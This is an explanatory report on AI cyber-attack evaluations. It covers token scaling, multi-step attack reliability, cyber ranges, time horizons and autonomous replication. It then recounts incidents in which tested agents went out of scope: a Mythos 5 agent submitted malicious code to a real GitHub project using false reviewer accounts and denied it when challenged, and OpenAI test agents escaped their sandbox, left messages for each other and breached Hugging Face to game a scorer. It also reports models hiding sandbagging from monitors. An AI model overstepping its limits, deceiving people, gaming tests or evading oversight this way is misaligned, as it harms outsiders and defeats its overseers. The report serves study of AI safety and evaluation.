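The range study found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing used per attempt, so going from 10 million tokens to 20 million helps about as much as going from 50 million to 100 million. Increasing the tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. The researchers saw no plateau, and the operator needed no particular skill to obtain the gain.

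AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives a hypothetical example in which a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds roughly five percentage points. In AISI's actual tests, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when their budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve them.

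Extra tokens let an agent notice a mistake, return to an earlier point and try something else. Older models gained little from them because they tended to get stuck and did not recover, but newer models gain much more. No model tested had finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

Runs of this size are inexpensive. At the developers' advertised prices, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, as AISI calculated. Among open-weight models, the same number cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was by far the weakest of these models on the range. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. A hypothetical model with the price of Opus 4.6 and a success rate of 3 in 10 would cost about $280 per completed attack.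 A government could easily spend a hundred times as much, and a criminal group quite possibly could too. But if performance rises logarithmically with spending, a hundredfold increase would bring only the gain from about seven doublings.

### Why long attacks fail

An attack of many steps can fail at any of them. Suppose that an agent has the same chance *p* of completing each of the 32 steps, that the outcomes are independent, and that one failure ends the attack. Its chance of finishing is *p* multiplied by itself 32 times:

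0.95^32 ≈ 0.19

0.98^32 ≈ 0.52

An agent that is 95% reliable at each step completes a 32-step attack only about 19% of the time, while one that is 98% reliable completes it about 52% of the time. A tester who checked each step separately would see hardly any difference between the two agents.

In reverse, the same calculation gives a per-step reliability of about 96.3% for an agent that finishes 3 attempts in 10, and about 98.4% for one that finishes 6 in 10. A modest improvement in individual skills can therefore turn an agent that rarely completes an attack into one that usually does, and people who track only completed attacks may see this as a sudden jump.

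Real agents can often retry a failed step. If the 95% agent gets one more independent attempt at any step it fails, its reliability rises to 99.75% per step, because only two failures in a row will stop it. Its chance of finishing rises to about 92%. Much of the benefit of a large token budget probably comes from such retries. Noticing the first failed attempt is therefore very valuable to a defender, since the attacker may not get a second.

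In practice, the risk of failure varies from step to step. If Mythos Preview had faced the same risk at each step and finished 3 times in 10, it would have completed about 18 steps on average. It averaged 22, which suggests that its failures were concentrated later in the attack, where the work was harder. Retries don't help much with a step that the model doesn't know how to do. AISI adds that it isn't possible to tell from a stalled run whether the agent lacked the attack skill or failed to keep its plan together.

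Evidence from many more networks supports the same conclusion. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to build test networks, called ranges, automatically from known vulnerabilities. An agent first attacked each vulnerable system separately to establish what a successful attacker would gain there. Other agents then linked systems so that the gains from one attack made the next possible. A range was accepted only if a complete trial attack succeeded, and 1,148 of 1,840 candidates passed.

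Each of these networks has three layers, so an attacker breaks in at the edge and then has to move inward twice. Of the runs in which agents got through the first layer, 24.5% to 47.0% failed to complete the rest. If the two later moves are equally hard, each succeeds about 73% to 87% of the time. At those rates, an attack with ten such moves would succeed only about 4% to 25% of the time without retries. Jiang and colleagues' method has the advantage that agents have already exploited the later vulnerabilities in isolation, so the results mostly measure how hard it is to carry an attack forward from inside a network.

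### Measuring skill in hours of human work

Cyber time horizons put results from many tasks on one scale. AISI defines the length of each of its single-skill tasks as the time a human expert would need. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Each model attempts the tasks with a simple harness and, in the standard version, 2.5 million tokens per task. Models generally succeed less often on longer tasks, so researchers can fit a curve to the results and find the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

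The 16 minutes refers to how long a security expert would take, not how long the model worked, and the figure applies only to tasks like those in the suite. The model may fail at other jobs that take an expert 16 minutes, because some problems that people solve quickly are hard for a model, and the reverse also happens.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. These rates multiply the horizon by about 2.8 and 5.9 a year, respectively. Leaving out any one model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results on software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI said it could not tell whether they were an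 isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

One reason it could not tell was that the suite had become too easy. Testers can find the task length at which a model starts to fail only if they have tasks that the model fails. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Such results show that a model's horizon is long but place almost no upper bound on it. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

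The token limit keeps the measure usable and comparable over time but makes it understate what models can do. AISI later estimated the horizon of the best models at about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is longer than the longest task in the suite that AISI described in May, so it probably relies on extrapolation. The estimate that attack skill doubles every 4.7 months also depends partly on the token budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget, which would shorten the doubling time by more than a third.

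### Eighteen models scored from network logs

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American defence and technology contractor, has published a large test that is a useful check on AISI's. For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the company gave 18 American and Chinese models control of an attacking machine and told them to take over a company-style network. The models issued commands one at a time, without a menu of tools or a more elaborate harness. Booz Allen repeated each condition and scored the models using network traffic, security logs, intrusion sensors and the record of the agent's commands. This evidence matters because a model can wrongly claim that it has broken in.

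The intrusion score reflects how many of seven stages a model completed, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Booz Allen ran the test once with a stolen employee login and once without. A second score reflects how well the model finds vulnerabilities in compiled software without seeing the source code. The overall index is the average of the two scores.

Claude Mythos scored highest, with 80 out of 100, compared with 49 for xAI's Grok-4.5 and 46 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When given the stolen login, Mythos took control of the network in every attempt. Three other models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, took full control at least once. Four more got as far as moving between machines, and only one of the 18 failed to get in at all. About two-thirds of the models reliably got into the network without a login. The models differed more in their ability to finish the attack than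 to start it, which fits the results from the ranges.

The models differed more in their ability to find flaws. Most of the stronger models could spot a flaw that the testers had planted in a small program. Only Anthropic's most advanced models identified a real flaw in a large software library, and only Claude Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it.

Booz Allen also found that Claude Sonnet, a weaker Anthropic model, rivalled Mythos when it ran in a harness built for attacks. If that holds generally, ranking models tested without such a harness is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with them. A low score may also sometimes reflect refusal rather than inability. OpenAI's general model refused a task that required stealth, while a version tuned for security work carried it out.

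The company has an interest in the subject, since it works for the American government and the report urges the United States to speed up the development of AI for both attack and defence. There is therefore reason to be careful with the report's language and its forecasts, such as the assessment that most models will be able to carry out a full attack within six months. The stage-by-stage results are more credible because they are based on logs and roughly agree with the work of AISI and CAISI.

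### Newer models and harder targets

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classes it as OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI means by this that the model, if suitably equipped and connected, can find zero-days in a wide range of well-protected systems and work out how to use them largely on its own.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests the company ran with OpenAI. On ten long scenarios, each requiring a complete attack with planning and recovery from setbacks, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved nine of the ten at least once. On short network-attack problems, Astra scored 100% and Sol 94%, so the newer model's advantage appeared mainly in long operations.

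Irregular also set the models 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaw or prepared path. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The challenges fall into four levels of predicted difficulty. These predictions seem rough, because Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges but only 30% of the "medium" ones. Neither model solved any at the "elite" level.

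On evasion tasks, however, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. A model can evidently become much better at getting through a network without becoming better at avoiding detection. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. This is compatible with OpenAI's "Critical" label, since a system can be well protected without being fully hardened, but no one has shown that a model can breach the best-defended networks.

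### Could a system keep itself running?

An agent that has taken over a server usually still runs on its developer's or operator's computers, so they can end the attack by shutting the agent down. To keep running after a shutdown, the agent would have to copy itself to machines outside their control and keep the copies working. Researchers call this autonomous replication.

In spring 2025, AISI released RepliBench, a benchmark for self-replication. It divides the task into obtaining money and computing power, copying out the model's weights, starting a copy on another computer, and keeping it there. The models of the time could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy weights out of weakly protected systems. They struggled to pass the identity checks that companies run on new customers and to set up copies that would keep running for long. The strongest model, Claude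 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten tries at each task. The researchers concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication.

These results are now old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a year before Claude Opus 4.6, and the range tests show how much models have improved since, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures are weak evidence about a model such as GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, still included simplified replication tasks, but testing these tasks separately has the same weakness as any other single-skill challenge, because an agent that can do every part may still fail to do them all in order, for weeks, while somebody tries to stop it.

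Hardware is a further obstacle. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, would fill about 1,000 gigabytes. Running a copy would require at least 13 specialised processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting memory for the text it is working on. Sending the weights over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours. A home router or a pump controller could not run such a model. It could run a small program that passes commands to and from a model elsewhere, but whoever hosts the model could cut off access.

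To run independent copies of itself, a system would therefore need rare, expensive machines, whose owners tend to notice unauthorized use. It might rent them, which requires an income and an account that passes identity checks. For most proprietary models, it would also have to steal its own weights, which an agent does not normally need to read in order to run. Open-weight models don't have to be stolen, because anyone can download them, including an agent running on one. Smaller models would fit on ordinary computers but are generally less skilled. The copies would also have to keep running through restarts, software updates and unpaid bills.

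None of that is impossible, and the AI systems that a given machine can run tend to become more capable. But The Last Ones tests almost none of it, because the range ends when the agent controls the network, at about the point where it would have to start maintaining its access.

### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones has no defenders to watch the logs, reset a stolen password or disconnect a machine, so the agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm. Real networks also contain much that is irrelevant to an attack, such as forgotten servers, half-working services and changes employees make during the day. An agent in a range can assume that a path exists because somebody built one, but on a real network it may spend a week looking for a path that isn't there.

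Detection could matter as much as skill. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes, but each of its 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting someone who ends the attack. By the same arithmetic as before, it finishes about 19% of the time. An agent that relies on repeated attempts would do worse, because each failed attempt is another chance of discovery. On a range without defenders, it can keep trying without that risk. Booz Allen calls its network "defended", and it had intrusion sensors, but the company used their records to score the models, which does less to stop an attack than having a person respond to the alarms.

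Cheating can also inflate the scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked sometimes tried a forbidden shortcut in cyber tests, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that ran the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, depending on the model. AISI's staff read the transcripts of their published tests by hand and believe that no successful cheating remains in the results. They acknowledge that ruling out cheating will become harder as models improve, and the problem has already affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

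Scores are also lower because testers cap the tokens a model can use, often give it a plain harness, and try only a few ways to get its best performance. A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to do so, could hide deliberate underperformance from the company's monitors, which gives some reason to doubt any low score from a model of that kind.

The published results probably understate what the best models could do against a small, weakly secured and unmonitored network if an attacker spent more and built a better harness. They probably overstate, by an unknown amount, what such an attacker could do with those models against a large, closely monitored network. AISI limited its conclusion in April to the first kind of network and to attackers who already have access to it. It has since been developing ranges with active defences.

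AISI and CAISI turned off the closed American models' system-level safeguards, which may block requests for an attack in the public versions. The scores therefore measure the help available to someone who stole the model, or to a developer running it internally without those safeguards. A customer with an ordinary account should find it harder to get the same help. For open-weight models, this difference between the tested and public versions largely disappears.

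## Tests of whether AI systems attack without being asked

Testers measure an agent's propensity to attack by giving it a legitimate task and defining what is in scope. They leave open an out-of-scope route that would help the agent, such as going through a stranger's server or the software that scores the test, and count how often the agent takes it. On a cyber range, by contrast, the tester tells the agent to attack.

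The measured rate depends on what testers count and how much of it they detect. AISI looked for cheating in its capture-the-flag tests, where the agent may hack only the target. A second language model read the full record of each run and flagged any action that broke the rules or went beyond the task. It can miss cases, so AISI treats the results as lower bounds. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with attempts to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6%, according to The Decoder. These rates include cheating that isn't a cyberattack, such as looking up an answer on the web.

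Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading the record of the run. The models AISI tested did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on the hardest problems in ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking challenges, and planted a second hidden string as bait in the software around the test. An agent could get the bait only by attacking something outside its task. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the bait in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did and solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to work around warnings and access barriers, or to cause unintended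 outcomes in simulated office work, such as purchases nobody had approved.

On this evidence Astra is much better behaved than its predecessor. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra and found the opposite.

### An unrequested attack through other people's software

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target uses and trusts. AISI built a simulation with no internet connection to see whether agents would attempt such an attack during a security test that didn't call for one. AISI switched off the model's cyber classifiers, which are separate models that block requests or outputs judged to aid an attack.

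Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. Astra then proposed attacking targets outside the test, picked a piece of third-party software and wrote malicious code for it. It invented identities to submit the code, made harmless contributions to build trust, and posted supportive comments under other false names until the simulated reviewer approved the change.

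Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The article doesn't give the number of runs, but 48 per model would fit these percentages, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If there were 48, the 95% intervals are about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.5's true rate could be as high as 7%, so it may not differ from Sol's.

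Help Net Security reports that AISI also ran the test with instructions rewritten to limit the agent to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did, and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

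| Result without system-level safeguards | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked the bait in very hard hacking problems | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Skill may explain part of the reversal. AISI's percentages count completed attacks, and Astra is much better than Sol at finishing long operations, so it would score higher even if both models started attacks equally often. Skill can't be the whole explanation, because AISI also found a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activity overall. The two organisations also gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training, and Astra may have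 learned to leave test software alone without learning the same restraint towards outside programmers.

The 29.2% also applies to an agent that has failed repeatedly, since the agent began with a summary of attempts that hadn't worked. An agent starting without that summary might behave better. AISI had reason to choose that starting point, because two months earlier an agent in one of its own tests had attacked a real software project after getting stuck.

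### The 122 runs with live internet access

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It did not plan the runs as a propensity test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and their developers' cyber classifiers were off. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

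Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. The agent mistook two real programmers for part of its target after coincidental matches in names and network records, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It submitted malicious code, disguised as an ordinary repair, to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It used a second false account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the change. When another user called the code malicious, the agent denied it, replaced the harmful part with a new version and claimed to have fixed an honest mistake.

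The project's maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people, and left hidden instructions where it expected other AI programming tools to read them. Another Mythos 5 agent published its own account details for agents working on the same challenge to use, and some did.

The GPT-5.6 Sol agent opened accounts with outside services and made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet. OpenAI says the set-up did not work and that there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server. AISI counted these actions as unsanctioned because the task did not require them and they involved real services outside the range.

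AISI found out on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. It stopped all the runs within an hour and has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

Agents went out of scope in ten of 122 runs, or 8.2%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs were independent, but they were not entirely independent, because some agents used what others had left behind. The rate also differed greatly between models. Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44.

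These rates don't apply to ordinary use, such as tidying a spreadsheet, because AISI had asked the agents to hack something, removed a safeguard that customers normally cannot remove, and set no explicit limits on what the agents could do online. In all 122 runs, the agents also attempted much the same challenge. AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

OpenAI ran a test closer to ordinary work by simulating how Astra would have handled tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about one in 1,600 tasks for Astra and one in 740 for Sol. In one flagged case Astra extracted a service's credential and used it to read workplace messages, and in another it bypassed an application's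 access controls to create users directly in the database. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did, although it had fewer flags overall. The examples resemble an employee exceeding their authority more than an attack on a stranger, but an agent that uses any credential it finds would intrude on somebody else's system if it found a credential for that system.

### METR's record of overreach

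METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a campaign newsletter from Secure AI Now, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their tasks, deceived their operators, or both. One agent designed an exploit to erase itself after running so that a check of the files would not reveal it.

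The incidents came from developers' published reports, cases that companies told METR about privately, and METR's own tests. METR (2026) rates each incident on how far the agent knowingly went past its limits and on what it did to avoid detection. About 25 of the 44 involved deception, according to URIBurner's summary of METR's findings, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. Because the collection doesn't record how many runs were uneventful, it can't be used to calculate how often overreach happens, and it is better evidence of the forms overreach takes.

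METR found that agents cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. That percentage excludes unsuccessful runs. If an agent attempts 100 such tasks, succeeds at 25 and cheats on four of those, the rate is 16%, but only 4% of all runs were successful cheats. Neither figure includes failed attempts to cheat. Much of the cheating also did not involve other people's machines, as when agents looked for the hidden checks that would grade their work.

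### Why agents go out of scope

Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, which may teach the agents to treat limits as obstacles. The evidence fits this explanation fairly well. AISI concluded that the agents in July acted as they did to solve the range, and the cheating that METR recorded also served the assigned task. But all the leading developers reward success, and their models still behave very differently. Anthropic later replayed the July incident from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack on GitHub in 83% of replays and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The models faced much the same situation, so most of the difference probably comes from how Anthropic trained each one. The 83% figure is not a reliable estimate for fresh runs, because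 Anthropic started from a transcript that had already gone wrong.

Greater skill doesn't seem to make a model cheat more. AISI found no clear trend across its cyber tests and thinks training methods matter more. But a more skilled agent can do more harm once it oversteps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run when told to attack it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An agent with Sol's propensity to overstep and Astra's skill would be more dangerous than Sol.

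Unclear scope explains some of the behaviour. AISI had not told the July agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training would not need telling. Clear rules help in some settings. When OpenAI gave agents in its simulated offices a written policy on when to ask for approval, the rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. A missing rule also doesn't explain Astra's occasional attacks under AISI's rewritten instructions.

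Agents also go out of scope more often when they can't solve a task by permitted means. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 55.4% on nearly impossible problems and 12.6% on AISI's ordinary cyber tasks, though the two tests differ in other ways. In one challenge that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test infrastructure. Some of the July runs had a similar fault, which led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. In others, the agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed for the intended solution.

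Willison called the July attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled classifiers. Those conditions explain why the agents were able to act, but not why Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of 43 runs while the six other models, with the same access, did so in one of 79. A cyber classifier can stop an attack without changing the model's tendency to start one. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, which is plausible but untested in these runs. Repeating the runs with the safeguards on would show how much the safeguards prevent.

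### When an agent suspects a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work, because its training has taught it what testers want to see, or worse, because nobody gets hurt in a simulation. Astra's results could be wrong in both directions. It may have left OpenAI's bait alone because it recognised the bait, and it may have attacked AISI's simulated programmers because it recognised that they were simulated. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its result.

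The July incident is more informative because the targets were real. At one point the agent wrote that "it seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real", but it went on to treat the programmers as part of the exercise.

In October 2026, AISI published an experiment on whether that mistake caused the attack. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes the method. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far and let it continue. In some versions, researchers edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. These edits didn't lower the rate of attack. When asked, the model often agreed that going ahead would do harm, and then went ahead. It wrongly argued that real targets were simulated, but never that simulated targets were real.

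AISI calls this motivated reasoning. If a sincere belief in the simulation had caused the attacks, evidence against that belief should have reduced them, so the belief looks more like an excuse than a cause. Another possibility is that Mythos 5 dismissed the edited summary as part of the test, since testers often tell models that their surroundings are real. In that case, the model would not have knowingly ignored a real victim, but an agent that mistakes a real person for a character in a test could still harm that person.

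Hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sandbox and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines how readily and how well models can tell tests from real use, as well as testing them for sabotage.

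A replay of real work, like OpenAI's simulation of its own staff's tasks, should give an agent fewer clues that it is being tested. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour in that simulation by reading the model's written reasoning, and also found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 may therefore be due to misbehaviour that no longer showed in the reasoning. Counts of how often a model suspects a test have the same problem, because a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down.

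## AI agents that entered real systems during training and testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 production workers, the programs that process datasets on the company's live service, and copied private code. OpenAI had told the agents to hack software inside the test, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

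OpenAI records the reasoning that its models write as they work, so there is an account of the agents' reasons, which intruders rarely leave. OpenAI's August technical report reconstructs the intrusion from the company's side. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside view based on about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

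### Tasks that no model could solve

The test was ExploitGym, which gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. The instructions said to use only the named flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Some of the named flaws cannot be exploited. ExploitGym's developers hadn't intended this, but it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

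Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test, but they account for 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved:

(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47

This is what one would expect if agents look for a forbidden route mainly when the permitted one is blocked.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had switched off the cyber classifiers for both models to measure their full skill. It also let some agents reason for much longer than its products allow, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox.

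OpenAI traces this probing partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent found that it could take full control of the machine, used that control to change the time, and received a reward for completing the task. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Other evidence that rewards teach agents to treat limits as obstacles is mostly circumstantial, but in this case OpenAI found the rewards themselves in its training records.

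### Warnings from May to July

The ExploitGym agents had no direct connection to the internet. They requested software packages from Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI ran on its research network. Many agents shared one Artifactory login.

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, a package store, but left a file there. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began leaving their own, turning Artifactory into a message board. Their shared login allowed them to write files, so they could post without breaking anything. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same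 time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a newly discovered flaw to gain administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool alerted staff the next day. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. The activity continued for another week, until it overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July.

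This time the responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had taken over Artifactory. They took Artifactory offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. But the incident response leaders did not realise that agents had been communicating, or why that mattered, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face intrusion as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The events of May make this description less convincing, because agents had already faced impossible tasks, kept trying, left messages for one another and reached the internet. Some of those tasks had nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

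### The route to Hugging Face

On 8 July, a day after testing resumed, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory and started a new message board. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's internet access, so it got out by exploiting further weaknesses in Artifactory.

Outside, the agents relied heavily on applications and credentials that other people had left exposed. A customer of the cloud computing company Modal had put a security-testing application online without a login, and agents took it over and used it as a base. The agents also stored files in an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, using a credential that somebody had exposed. On 10 July an agent found the credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the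 message board. OpenAI counts 14 valid credentials, whereas Wijk and colleagues mention two.

With these credentials, agents could upload files to Hugging Face as its users do. Early on 11 July, one agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to reveal private information, including credentials for the live service. That afternoon, another upload made a server run an agent's command. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access on several clusters, which are groups of machines that run a company's software. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network and internal messaging platform, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent altered a private repository, but the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July.

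The agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers by using an ordinary user's credential they had found to upload files that exploited software flaws. The credential alone would not have given them access to the servers, but they could not have uploaded the files without it.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* (Gold, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. On 16 July, the company announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, asking whether its own data was safe.

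The alert that OpenAI received on 19 July was about a different attack, in which agents attacked OpenAI's research network. A monitoring tool had flagged unusual requests. That day, agents gained control of a cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Some of these agents ran on another unreleased model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra. They had found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator rights.

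OpenAI began stopping the tests within hours. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

The alert came six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. If the agents hadn't gone on to attack OpenAI, the company might have taken longer to discover that they were its own. Hugging Face might still have connected them to OpenAI, since it came across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

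OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but staff also received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. Earlier detection only helps if somebody is willing to stop a test that may turn out to be harmless. In Daily Sabah's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue, triggering 'unprecedented' breach*, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, says more broadly that laboratories and government testers need to be able to contain such agents, monitor them and warn the parties affected, but currently cannot.

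### Why the agents attacked

According to Gold, the model broke in because it inferred that Hugging Face probably had the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report similarly describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues found a different motive.

Within hours of starting the new message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the correct flag for any task, including the impossible ones. But they had also read the academic paper on ExploitGym, and believed from it that the records of their runs would also be checked and that any agent that hadn't used the named flaw would fail. They put most of their effort into getting around this second check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records of other test runs there, or code that would show how the scoring worked.

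OpenAI had not actually installed the second check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when new arrivals peaked. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or the records of other runs. The main motive was the scorer for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. Since most agents wanted both, the disagreement with OpenAI is smaller than it first appears. The investigators also had no time to check the classifications carefully. On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and there is no sign that they wanted to harm Hugging Face.

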